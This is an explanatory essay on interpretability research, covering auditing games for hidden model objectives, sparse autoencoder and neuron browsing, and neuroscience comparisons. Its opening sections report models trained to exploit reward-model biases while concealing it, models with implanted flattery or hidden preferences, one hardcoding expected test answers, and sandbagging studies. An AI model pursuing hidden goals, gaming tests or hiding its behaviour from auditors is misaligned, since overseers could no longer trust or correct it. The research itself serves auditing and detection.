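In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. The objective was to take advantage of biases in reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's replies during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for replies that recommend films. They then trained it to exploit these biases and to avoid admitting that it did so.

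Three teams identified the objective, according to the United Nations University's summary, *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*. The fourth team, which could send messages to the model but had no access to its training data or activations, failed. Features from a sparse autoencoder helped auditors connect the model's odd behaviour to the invented documents, sometimes when semantic search (searching by meaning) of the training data had failed. In other cases, semantic search worked about as well.

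The investigators didn't know the answer, which makes the game more informative than a demonstration. But it can't separate the value of features from the value of the training data, because the fourth team had neither. The sample is also tiny. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance it would be the fourth team.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that the autoencoder in the original game had been trained on the invented documents, which made it more likely to have features for them. They built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and examined it with an ordinary dictionary from Goodfire. For each feature, they added up its activations at the start of the model's replies over many prompts, then looked at the 20 features with the highest totals.

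One of these, feature 30277, was active on the invented documents and where the model exploited a bias, for example by adding a country's population in brackets, using needless decimals or urging the user to vote. In the original Llama model, however, it responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and sometimes to text about AI. A visitor who saw only examples from the original model would probably have labelled it as technical writing and moved on. The researchers already knew the hidden objective when they found the feature, and they aren't sure the feature would have helped a team that didn't know it.

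### Audits by AI agents

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have therefore given the task to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the objective from the Marks game in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Both percentages may be too high, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent. Anthropic says that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. Agents commonly failed by fixating on an early hypothesis.

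Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *AuditBench*. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. Their agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and sometimes had an extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if one of its ten final guesses was right.

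The sparse-autoencoder tool was an automatic form of open-ended browsing. It ran the model on 50 general prompts, listed the 50 most active features at each token, and removed places where the features seemed unrelated. On average, it helped little with any type of model. With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which didn't use the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. In that tool, a second language model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

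Features made a clear difference for one model, which was sceptical of laws regulating AI:

| Tools | Successful attempts out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 1 |
| Chat and sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Chat and machine-written descriptions of activations | 14 |
| Chat and plain-text continuations | 15 |

Features about AI governance and criticism of governments led the agent to ask about AI policy, and the answers revealed the behaviour. Supporters think browsing should work this way, but the result calls for some caution because the researchers had used this model while developing their tools. Luck could also explain the result. If the features made no difference, a gap as large as 1 against 8 would still appear in roughly one comparison in 130, so one could occur by chance somewhere among 56 models.

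Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The tool found a good clue, a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. This is a problem for browsing, because its main purpose is to suggest hypotheses. However, people or more capable agents might make better use of the same clue.

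Chatting may also look better in these audits than it would elsewhere. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent had to find biases that researchers had planted in models. Chatting worked much better when a model's written reasoning openly used the bias (correlation 0.79). Browsing should matter most for behaviours that a model doesn't put into words. Each use of an internal tool also counted as two of the agent's turns, which is sensible because reading features takes time away from asking questions.

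All these audits used behaviours that researchers had implanted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary considerably with the training method, and that it is unclear whether they apply to behaviours that arise naturally. There is also little evidence about human auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game about models that deliberately perform below their ability, but the game had only one team of auditors, and the researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after it ended, when they knew the answers. None of these audits compared people who had a feature browser with people who had everything except the browser.

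### Working habits for browsers

Several habits can help people tell whether they have learned something from browsing, though the evidence for these habits varies. Feature 1544 is a convenient example of how to apply them.

One useful practice is to write down a prediction before looking. If feature 1544 responds to encoded text, it should be active on a page of a novel written in Base64 and mostly inactive on random data in the same format. A prediction is most useful when it is specific, as in Birardi's test of the "Kansas" group. It also helps to decide in advance what would count against an idea, as shown by the auditing agents that fixated on early hypotheses. The evidence for this practice is limited to cases like these, since none of the user studies described earlier compared people who made predictions with people who didn't.

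Sampling a feature's examples at random has better support, since the Arabic and Golden Gate Bridge features both look more specific in their top examples than they are. Choosing pages at random matters too. Someone who understands 15 out of 20 random pages can estimate that they would understand between about 53% and 89% of all pages. They could not make this estimate if they had found the pages by following interesting links.

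The evidence is probably strongest for testing a label on new text. Huang and colleagues did this and found that even OpenAI's best-scoring explanations were often wrong. Bricken and colleagues included such a test in their automatic ratings, checking each label on 540 tokens that Claude had not seen.

The Mythos result shows why claims about a unit's effect need to be tested with an intervention. The test also needs a comparison, because suppressing random features was often enough to remove the original answer in Birardi and Paulo's swaps. For feature 1544, one could ablate it on encoded text and check whether this worsens the model's predictions more than ablating a random feature of similar strength does.

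People can also browse a null model, such as an untrained network, whose pages can look surprisingly meaningful. When Bricken and colleagues browsed the features of their shuffled model, they could make little sense of any except those for single tokens. This suggests that careful readers can notice a difference that automatic scores miss, but the researchers knew which model they were looking at. A fairer test would mix pages from both models in random order and ask the reader which came from the trained one.

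## The return to single neurons in 2026

Most of the browsing and auditing described above relied on dictionary features, because by 2023 many researchers had decided that neurons were too polysemantic to be worth reading. Several groups challenged this view in 2026. In January, a team from Stanford University and Transluce, the lab behind the Monitor chat viewer, reported that neurons can account for some behaviours about as compactly as features can. In October, a researcher who had helped make the case against neurons published a long essay claiming that most neurons are readable.

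### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies should have compared features with the activations of an MLP's neurons, not with the individual numbers in the MLP's output. Each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed direction, and the MLP adds the sum of the results to the residual stream. Each number in this output mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons, so nothing encourages it to have a meaning of its own. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, and the researchers suspect that this encourages concepts to line up with single neurons.

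They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". Each sentence had a partner that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 pairs to choose the units that mattered and 40 new pairs to test the choice. They scored each unit by

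attribution = Δ*a* × ∂*m*/∂*a*

where Δ*a* is the difference in the unit's activation between the two sentences and *m* is the gap between the logits of the right and wrong verbs. The gradient comes from a simplified copy of the model with frozen attention patterns, much like the copy behind an attribution graph. This method, called RelP, needs one backward pass through the model, while the usual alternative needed ten.

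The researchers then kept the units with the highest scores, set all the others to their average activations, and measured

faithfulness = (*m* with the kept units − *m* with none) / (*m* in the full model − *m* with none)

If the gap is 4 in the full model, 0 when every unit is set to its average, and 3.8 when only the chosen units are left intact, then faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. They also ran the opposite test, in which they set only the chosen units to their averages and checked that the gap nearly disappeared.

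Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than those made of MLP outputs. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect results on both tests, as good as those from sparse autoencoder features. This total counts a neuron separately at every token, so the number of different neurons may be lower. Neurons also need no extra training, and they leave no error nodes because their values are the model's own activations.

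The neurons in a small circuit may not be readable, though. Two hundred neurons could control the choice between "does" and "do" while each has several other roles in other text. In a second experiment, which is more relevant to browsing, the team repeated the Dallas-to-Austin study in Llama and found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state. Steering these sets changed the answer. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result for arithmetic, in which 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B perform addition for plain numbers and also for months, weekdays and hours.

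*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which also appeared in January, instead starts from the premise that polysemantic neurons are widespread. It uses several cooperating AI agents to describe them.

### Neuron 4e:55

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay that he calls informal and a working hypothesis. Cammarata, who had worked on both *Zoom In* and OpenAI's 2023 explanations, argues that researchers, including himself, misread the evidence that turned the field away from neurons.

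Cammarata's best-known example is the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1, 4e:55. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the 2020 description of it as a neuron that responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". It became the standard example of a neuron that mixes unrelated things. In 2026, Cammarata opened a grid of its images that he had seen hundreds of times and asked, apparently for the first time, what single thing they might have in common. He decided almost at once that it was a V shape.

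Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* explains that a cat's pointed face and a car's front seen at an angle both have this shape, and that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds fox faces and V-shaped flames to these examples. Rounded shapes lower the neuron's activation, and Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* lists a snail's shell and a Dobermann's face among things that don't activate it.

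The pool table and the train are the best evidence for the new reading, because nobody who thought the neuron responded to cats and cars would have predicted them. The Dobermann is a harder case because its face is also fairly pointed, so someone who had only the words "V shape" could easily guess wrong. It is also unclear how a V shape accounts for cat legs.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share a V shape. Both readings could therefore be partly right. If a paper cone activates the neuron as strongly as a cat does, the shape alone is probably enough to explain the neuron's response. If cats and cars activate it much more strongly than other V shapes do, the old description contains information that the new one lacks.

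Cammarata also rejects the example that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. In that example, a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, and the researchers assumed that later neurons would recover the car from the combination. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

InceptionV1's last layer was hard to interpret, with almost no clear neurons, but he blames the network's architecture and weak tools. When he trained a version of the same size on the same data, with more modern design changes, he judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He repeated this with networks across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, while larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

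These results are hard to reconcile with those of Zimmermann and colleagues, who found in 2023 that people understood newer image networks no better than the original InceptionV1. But their participants were scored on how well they matched photographs to randomly chosen units, whereas the new figure is based on whether a neuron seemed interpretable. Repeating the 2023 task on the retrained network would show whether other people also find its neurons clearer.

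### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. In one example, a neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". On this account, each new meaning is added for a reason that someone could find by watching the neuron through training. Under superposition, the network puts things in the same neuron only because they rarely occur together, so a reader learns almost nothing from the grouping.

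*I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the essay's description of another neuron, which responded mostly to "pr" but also to Base64 strings in web addresses and to some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But when he decoded the addresses, they contained words with "pr", and translating the Bengali revealed the same kind of link.

The hypothesis would explain why a neuron's examples look varied, but it wouldn't make every neuron easy to label. A few small steps can connect things that have little in common, such as "iy" and "do it yourself". A browser user who sees only the trained neuron needs to know both meanings to predict its activations, whichever explanation of their origin is right.

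### The two poles of a neuron

Many current language models use neurons that can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Such a neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, *g* and *u*, and its activation is

*a* = *u* × *g* / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

The part with *g* acts as a gate. If *g* is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when *u* is 2 and about −5.7 when *u* is −2. If *g* is −3, the gate is nearly closed, and the activation stays within 0.3 of zero for either value of *u*. Since the neuron adds its activation times a fixed direction to the residual stream, a negative activation pushes the output the opposite way from a positive one. Researchers therefore interpret the positive and negative sides, called poles, separately.

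A page that shows only a neuron's highest activations would leave out all its negative ones. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, give an example from Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron promotes the word "John" when the subject is either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. It does this only through negative activations, and an existing machine-written description of the neuron doesn't mention John.

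This neuron responds to two unrelated subjects, but its output does only one job. Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to know what a neuron contributes on a particular text, but it doesn't measure the share of neurons that have a single meaning across all texts.

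### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

The essay's most quoted figures come from audits of language models:

| Year | Model | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons | 1.7% interpretable |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | About 70% have one main meaning |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood |

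thezvi points out that the figures in the table don't measure the same thing, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% can't be read simply as progress. The 1.7% figure comes from OpenAI's project and uses what Cammarata calls its most generous measure. The other figures estimate the share of neurons or poles that have one main job, and an auditor could agree that a neuron has one job without being able to predict its activation on each token.

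The units also differ. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and most of those would still have two jobs in total.

The new audit uses GPT-2 XL, the same model as in 2023. Its random sample of 500 puts the true share between about 66% and 74%, if the judgements are right. So most of the rise must come from better tools, a looser standard or both, rather than from newer models having cleaner neurons. The published percentages don't show how much tools and standards each contributed, but scoring the new descriptions by OpenAI's 2023 method would help to separate the two effects.

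Cammarata acknowledges that the Qwen figure depends on whether weak activations are counted, since they add related meanings. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Considering only strong activations in the sets he examined more closely, he estimates that closer to 97% of poles aren't arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small. He had removed the overall score from a draft but restored it because early readers wanted at least a rough number.

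### Nanda, Potts and Hilton

Some reactions were ecstatic, and one OpenAI employee thought the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. People who study the insides of models were generally calmer. Leo Gao had noticed in 2023 that GPT-4's explanations were too broad, and an observer quoted by thezvi listed him among those who thought the essay was merely fine.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with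 one for socks, might contribute to a plan for taking over the world.

*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports two more objections. Christopher Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and says it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

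Hilton's and Cammarata's figures can both be true. A person could know the main function of 90% of a model's neurons and still be able to explain almost nothing the model does, because that depends on how the neurons work together. Neuroscientists have also faced the separate question of whether a complete list of parts would explain a system.

The essay partly answers Nanda's complaint about definitions. Cammarata doesn't think it matters much whether two closely related meanings count as one or two. He cares more about why they share a neuron, and suggests treating such a neuron as one unit with a few grouped meanings. This is reasonable for someone studying how networks learn, but less satisfying for someone reading a label, who needs to know about the second meaning however closely related it is.

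He replies that understanding a whole network gets easier as the work goes on, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He describes as highly speculative the further idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

Potts's criticism that the essay is a hunch was stronger in October than it is now, because a companion paper with measurements appeared on 10 November.

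### The companion paper

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and two colleagues, examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This gives some support to describing neurons by their strong activations, although a small average increase in loss can hide larger increases on rare tasks.

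For each neuron, the team traced which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output. They then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The paper makes a weaker claim than the essay's title, stating that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic and that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what counts as a single concept.

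### Descriptions too broad to fail

The main worry about all these audits is that people can nearly always find a phrase that covers a varied set of examples. "Pointed things" covers cats, cars and flames, but so does "physical objects". In the 2021 BERT study, even random directions usually seemed to have a theme.

Tigges and colleagues address this by making predictions from their descriptions, which AI agents write after running experiments on the neuron. They report three main results:

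- A language model that reads the description can tell passages on which the neuron is active from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When a model simulates the neuron's strong activations from the description, the simulation repairs 73% of the damage caused by ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
- Models can use the descriptions to write text that activates neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

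The 95% figure is weak evidence that the descriptions are narrow enough. For example, a neuron might respond only to Colorado but be described as "US states". Suppose the description is tested on equal numbers of passages that activate the neuron and random passages, 2% of which mention a state. It would be right on all of the first group and 98% of the second, for an accuracy of 99%. If the random passages were replaced with passages about Utah and Texas, its accuracy would fall to 50%, no better than chance.

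Writing examples that activate a neuron very strongly doesn't show that the description is complete. A person who thought that 4e:55 detected only cats might still produce a picture that activated it very strongly. The simulation is the most demanding of the three, because a vague description gives poor guidance on how strongly the neuron responds to each token. But it covers only the neuron's high activations, so it doesn't show how the neuron behaves elsewhere.

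A fair test would use inputs on which rival descriptions disagree. For 4e:55, someone who hasn't seen its activations could collect new images of these kinds:

| Image | "V shape" predicts | "Cats and cars" predicts |
|---|---|---|
| An ice-cream cone | Active | Inactive |
| A cat with a round face and folded ears | Inactive | Active |
| The flat front of a small car | Inactive | Active |
| A dinner plate | Inactive | Inactive |

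The people who proposed each description would have to settle its wording before the test, including what counts as a V. Other people would then use that wording to predict the activations. Repeating the process for random directions, with as much effort spent on each description, could show whether it can make anything look meaningful.

The test should also penalise descriptions that are too broad. If 30% of ordinary photographs contain a V shape and the neuron is strongly active on 1%, then at most one in thirty photographs that fit the description strongly activates the neuron. The description might still be correct, but a visitor to the neuron's page would need to know what else an image must contain to activate it strongly.

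The choice of test inputs also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) replies to both Goodfire publications that researchers wanted interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that works on ordinary web text may fail in those situations. A fair test would therefore include text from sources other than those used to describe the neuron, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended for BERT.

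### New tools and collections of neurons

Cammarata's new reading of 4e:55 came from looking again at an old grid of images, so better tools can't account for it. Better tools probably matter more for language models. In 2023, GPT-4 mostly wrote its explanations from a fixed set of passages. The agents of 2026 can propose an explanation, run an experiment and revise it, and they can trace a neuron's connections. They still make mistakes. One tool looked only at the preceding text, so it missed that some "unrelated jobs" of the Titanic neuron were predictions that the word "boat" came next.

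Some of the new material is public. Goodfire has put a neuron atlas online with the companion paper, and Cammarata's essay links to a browser for his retrained InceptionV1. Visitors to Neuronpedia can also browse its 8.6 million neurons.

Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). A Claude agent or a simple search program chose neurons by looking at the text that activated them most strongly, machine-written descriptions and their effects on the model's output, much as a person would with a browser. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models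 that had been trained further, where comparing each neuron with its earlier version can reveal what changed.

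## Whether a catalogue of parts explains the whole: evidence from neuroscience

Websites now hold millions of pages about single neurons and features, and AI agents can label these parts faster than people can read the labels. Cammarata expects each explained neuron to make its neighbours easier to explain. If so, understanding should grow as the catalogue fills. But someone could label every part of a system and still not know how it works. Neuroscientists have some evidence on this question because they have mapped every neuron in a few small brains.

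### The 302 neurons of a worm

In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. They traced the neurons and their connections through electron-microscope images of thin slices of the animal.

The diagram proved a good guide for experiments. To learn how the worm backs away from a light touch, for example, researchers used the diagram to choose neurons, destroyed them with a laser, and watched what the worm could no longer do. By 2013, experiments had shown that over 60% of the worm's neuron types play a role in at least one behaviour.

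The connections were harder to understand. The sensory neurons that detect a touch on the tail have 31 synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, onto 11 classes of neurons. The worm needs only one of those classes to respond to the touch, and that class receives just two chemical synapses and two electrical ones from the sensory neurons. For a touch on the head, two synapses out of 58 provide the essential link. In both cases, the most important route was not the one with the most synapses. Biologists' early guesses about how information flows through the diagram were largely incorrect.

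The same wiring can support opposite behaviours. The chemical synapses of a sensory neuron called ADL make the worm *C. elegans* avoid a pheromone, while the neuron's electrical synapses encourage the worm to gather with others. The wiring diagram shows both routes but not which one the worm is using. It also leaves out neuropeptides, molecules that carry signals between neurons with no synapse between them. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft map of this signalling, in which several of the main hubs are neurons that researchers had hardly studied.

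Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, writes that the functions of many of the worm's neurons are still unknown. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* reports that the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, neural activity and behaviour is also unresolved, although some features of the wiring do predict function. For example, highly connected neurons are closely linked to brain-wide activity patterns, and inhibiting several of them disrupts those patterns. The wiring map has helped biologists find out what many neurons do, but forty years after it was made, they still can't use it to work out how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour.

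### Predicting a fly's behaviour from its wiring

The fruit fly has a much larger brain, and the results so far are more encouraging. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) mapped 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses in the brain of one female fly. At the time, maps of mammal brains covered only pieces. Other researchers sorted the fly's neurons into more than 8,400 types. Anyone can look up a neuron in Codex, an online browser, much as they would look up a unit on Neuronpedia.

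*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) turned this map into a simulation. A simulated neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold, which raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron it connects to in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The only number the researchers could adjust was the effect of a single synapse. When they stimulated the simulated fly's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that lifts its proboscis (the feeding tube) fired every time. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations.

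They then stimulated 106 types of neuron in the simulation and, using light, in living flies:

| | Fly lifted its proboscis | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation predicted that it would | 10 | 1 |
| Simulation predicted that it would not | 4 | 91 |

The simulation was correct for 95% of the types, but always predicting no movement would have been correct for 87%. A more informative result is that the simulation found 10 of the 14 types that move the proboscis, with one false alarm.

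The simulation missed one type of neuron that seems to depend on neuropeptides, which it leaves out. It missed another type that seems to work by inhibiting a neuron that would otherwise inhibit the movement. All the simulated neurons are silent until something excites them, so this neuron had nothing to inhibit.

Shiu and colleagues chose feeding partly because biologists already knew which neurons detect sugar and which move the proboscis. The wiring diagram supplied the part of the circuit between them.

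Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The wiring came from connectome data, but 734 other values were unknown, such as the strength of a synapse between two given types. The researchers set these by training the model to detect motion in videos, without using recordings from real neurons.

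The researchers trained 50 such models and compared the best ones with results from 26 earlier studies. Together, these models correctly predicted whether a cell responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer for all 32 cell types for which biologists knew the answer. Both the wiring and the training mattered. Models with the right wiring but random values were poor at predicting which direction of motion a cell prefers, and trained models given only which cell types connect to which were poor at predicting activity in general.

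Wiring alone does not determine how a cell type called T4c responds to motion. In real flies, it responds to upward motion. The 50 models all had the same wiring and training, yet T4c preferred upward motion in some, downward motion in others, and no direction in the rest. The models that matched real flies detected motion best, but only by a small margin, with an average error of 5.297 compared with 5.316 and 5.357 for the other two groups.

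However, when the researchers kept only the models that were correct for T4c, those models were also correct for two of the cell types that feed into it. This supports Cammarata's idea that explaining one neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing. But the researchers needed working models of the whole circuit to draw this conclusion, and a list with a separate label for each cell type would not have been enough.

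Researchers can also read the same map in different ways. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* notes that earlier analyses found short paths between almost any two neurons in the fly's brain, which could mean that signals spread easily across it, but its own analysis suggests that small groups of neurons work largely independently. Experiments that disturb neurons will have to settle the question. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) infers from wiring that six cell types help the fly see shapes, a prediction that such experiments will also have to test.

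### A microprocessor playing Donkey Kong

When a connectome doesn't explain a brain, the cause could be missing data. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ruled this out by studying a device that engineers already understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor in early home computers and the Atari game console, with 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches). They knew every connection and could record every transistor and disable any of them. They then applied standard neuroscience methods while the processor started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

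In one experiment, researchers disabled each transistor in a processor in turn and checked which of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each affected one or two games, so a researcher who knew nothing about processors might think that some of them were specifically for running Donkey Kong.

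Transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition. Suppose that, of the three games tested, only Donkey Kong needs a certain kind of addition while it starts up. Disabling a transistor used for that addition would stop Donkey Kong and leave the other two games running, but it would also stop any untested game that needs the same addition. The label "Donkey Kong transistor" would fit the evidence from the three games but be wrong about what the transistor does.

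Neuroscientists also plot tuning curves, which show how a neuron's firing rate changes with some property of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few were strongly tuned, but none of the five transistors they present is directly involved in setting the brightness. This tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. A unit page with a clear theme can mislead a reader in the same way if the theme only tends to appear alongside whatever the unit responds to.

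Other methods found some true facts, such as patterns of activity that followed the processor's clock. But none of them led to the explanation that engineering students learn, in which the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits that carry it out. That explanation describes larger parts, such as adders and the registers that store numbers, and how the output of each depends on its input. It hardly mentions individual transistors. A catalogue with a perfect page for every transistor would not contain this level of explanation unless someone also worked out how to group the transistors.

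*A dynamical perspective* compares the microprocessor study with the analysis of gene activity in single cells, where biologists have detailed data but often lack a satisfying account of how genes regulate one another.

Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from processors. Brains evolved, their neurons behave partly at random and work in parallel, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. But they argue that many of the differences should make the processor easier to understand, since it has only one type of transistor and nothing about it is random. They see little reason to think that methods that fail on a processor would work better on a brain.

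This reply leaves out an important difference between a processor and a neural network. Donkey Kong is a program in memory, and the processor follows its instructions without containing anything specific to the game. Most of what a neural network can do comes from its own weights, although a prompt also affects what it does. Looking for a neuron that represents cats is therefore more reasonable than looking for a transistor that represents Donkey Kong.

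The choice of behaviour also made the results harder to interpret. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more by disabling transistors if the processor had repeated a single operation. The experiments on subject-verb agreement in the previous section come closer to this, because they isolate a single grammatical choice.

### Deleting neurons from image networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tried similar experiments on artificial networks. They wanted to know whether neurons that respond to one category of image matter more than neurons with no obvious preference. They measured each unit's preference, or class selectivity, as

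selectivity = (*m* − *r*) / (*m* + *r*)

where *m* is the unit's average activation for the category that activates it most and *r* is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 4 / 8, or 0.5. If it were active only for cats, its selectivity would be 1.

The researchers set one unit at a time to zero, measured how much worse the network became, and compared this with the unit's selectivity:

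- In a network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.095.
- In a network for small photographs, it was −0.428, so deleting selective units tended to do less harm. Most of this effect came from the early layers.
- In a larger network trained on ImageNet, deleting selective units did no more harm than deleting the others.

*Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018), an article for general readers, reports that easily interpreted "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing ones. The units with the clearest pages in a neuron browser may therefore not be the ones that matter most.

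However, a unit can be easy to understand without being selective for a category. A neuron that detects curves might be active for cats, cars and teapots alike, so its selectivity would be close to 0 even though "curves" would be a good label. Morcos and colleagues say they didn't test selectivity for features of this kind. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes an experiment by Ukita in which deleting neurons that strongly preferred lines at a certain angle did more harm than deleting neurons with a weaker preference.

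Deleting one unit at a time can also make important units look useless if others carry the same information. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that selectivity seemed mildly beneficial when other researchers deleted several units together.

Matthew Leavitt and Morcos later avoided deletion by training networks to be more or less selective from the start. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that more selective networks coped better with images altered to fool them, while less selective ones coped better with natural distortions. It also finds that selective neurons are important early in training. Whether selective neurons matter therefore depends on what the network has to do and on the stage of training at which researchers test it.

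### Comparing brains with artificial networks

In an interview with Mounk, *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the interpretability researcher David Bau said that neuroscientists can take five years to study a handful of neurons in a mouse, while computer scientists can look at billions of signals in an artificial network within minutes. He said the challenge now is to sift through the data and make sense of it.

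Several of the problems with the worm's wiring diagram therefore don't arise for artificial networks. Researchers with access to a network know the exact strength of every connection and whether it is positive or negative, and there are no neuropeptides for them to miss. Every exact copy of a model also has the same weights, whereas *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* reports that connection strength is surprisingly variable within and between flies.

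Lappalainen and colleagues measured how much knowing connection strengths helps to predict neurons' activity. They used artificial networks that read handwritten digits as stand-ins for brains. For each network, they trained a substitute with the same wiring on the same task, then compared the activity of matching neurons. When they knew only which neurons were connected, the correlation was 0.85 for networks with 10% of the possible connections but 0.38 for those with 80%. When they also had rough estimates of the strengths, it was above 0.9 however many connections there were.

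But predicting activity is weaker evidence of understanding for an artificial network than for a fly. Anyone who has a language model's weights can run the model and read off every activation without understanding any of them. The microprocessor is a closer comparison here, because Jonas and Kording also had exact wiring and complete recordings and could change anything, yet their methods still gave misleading results. Better access makes it easier to test an explanation, but researchers still have to come up with the right one.

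Like the worm, a language model can use the same wiring in different ways. Its attention patterns change from one prompt to the next, so information can take different routes through the model even though the weights are fixed. An attribution graph shows the routes for only one prompt.

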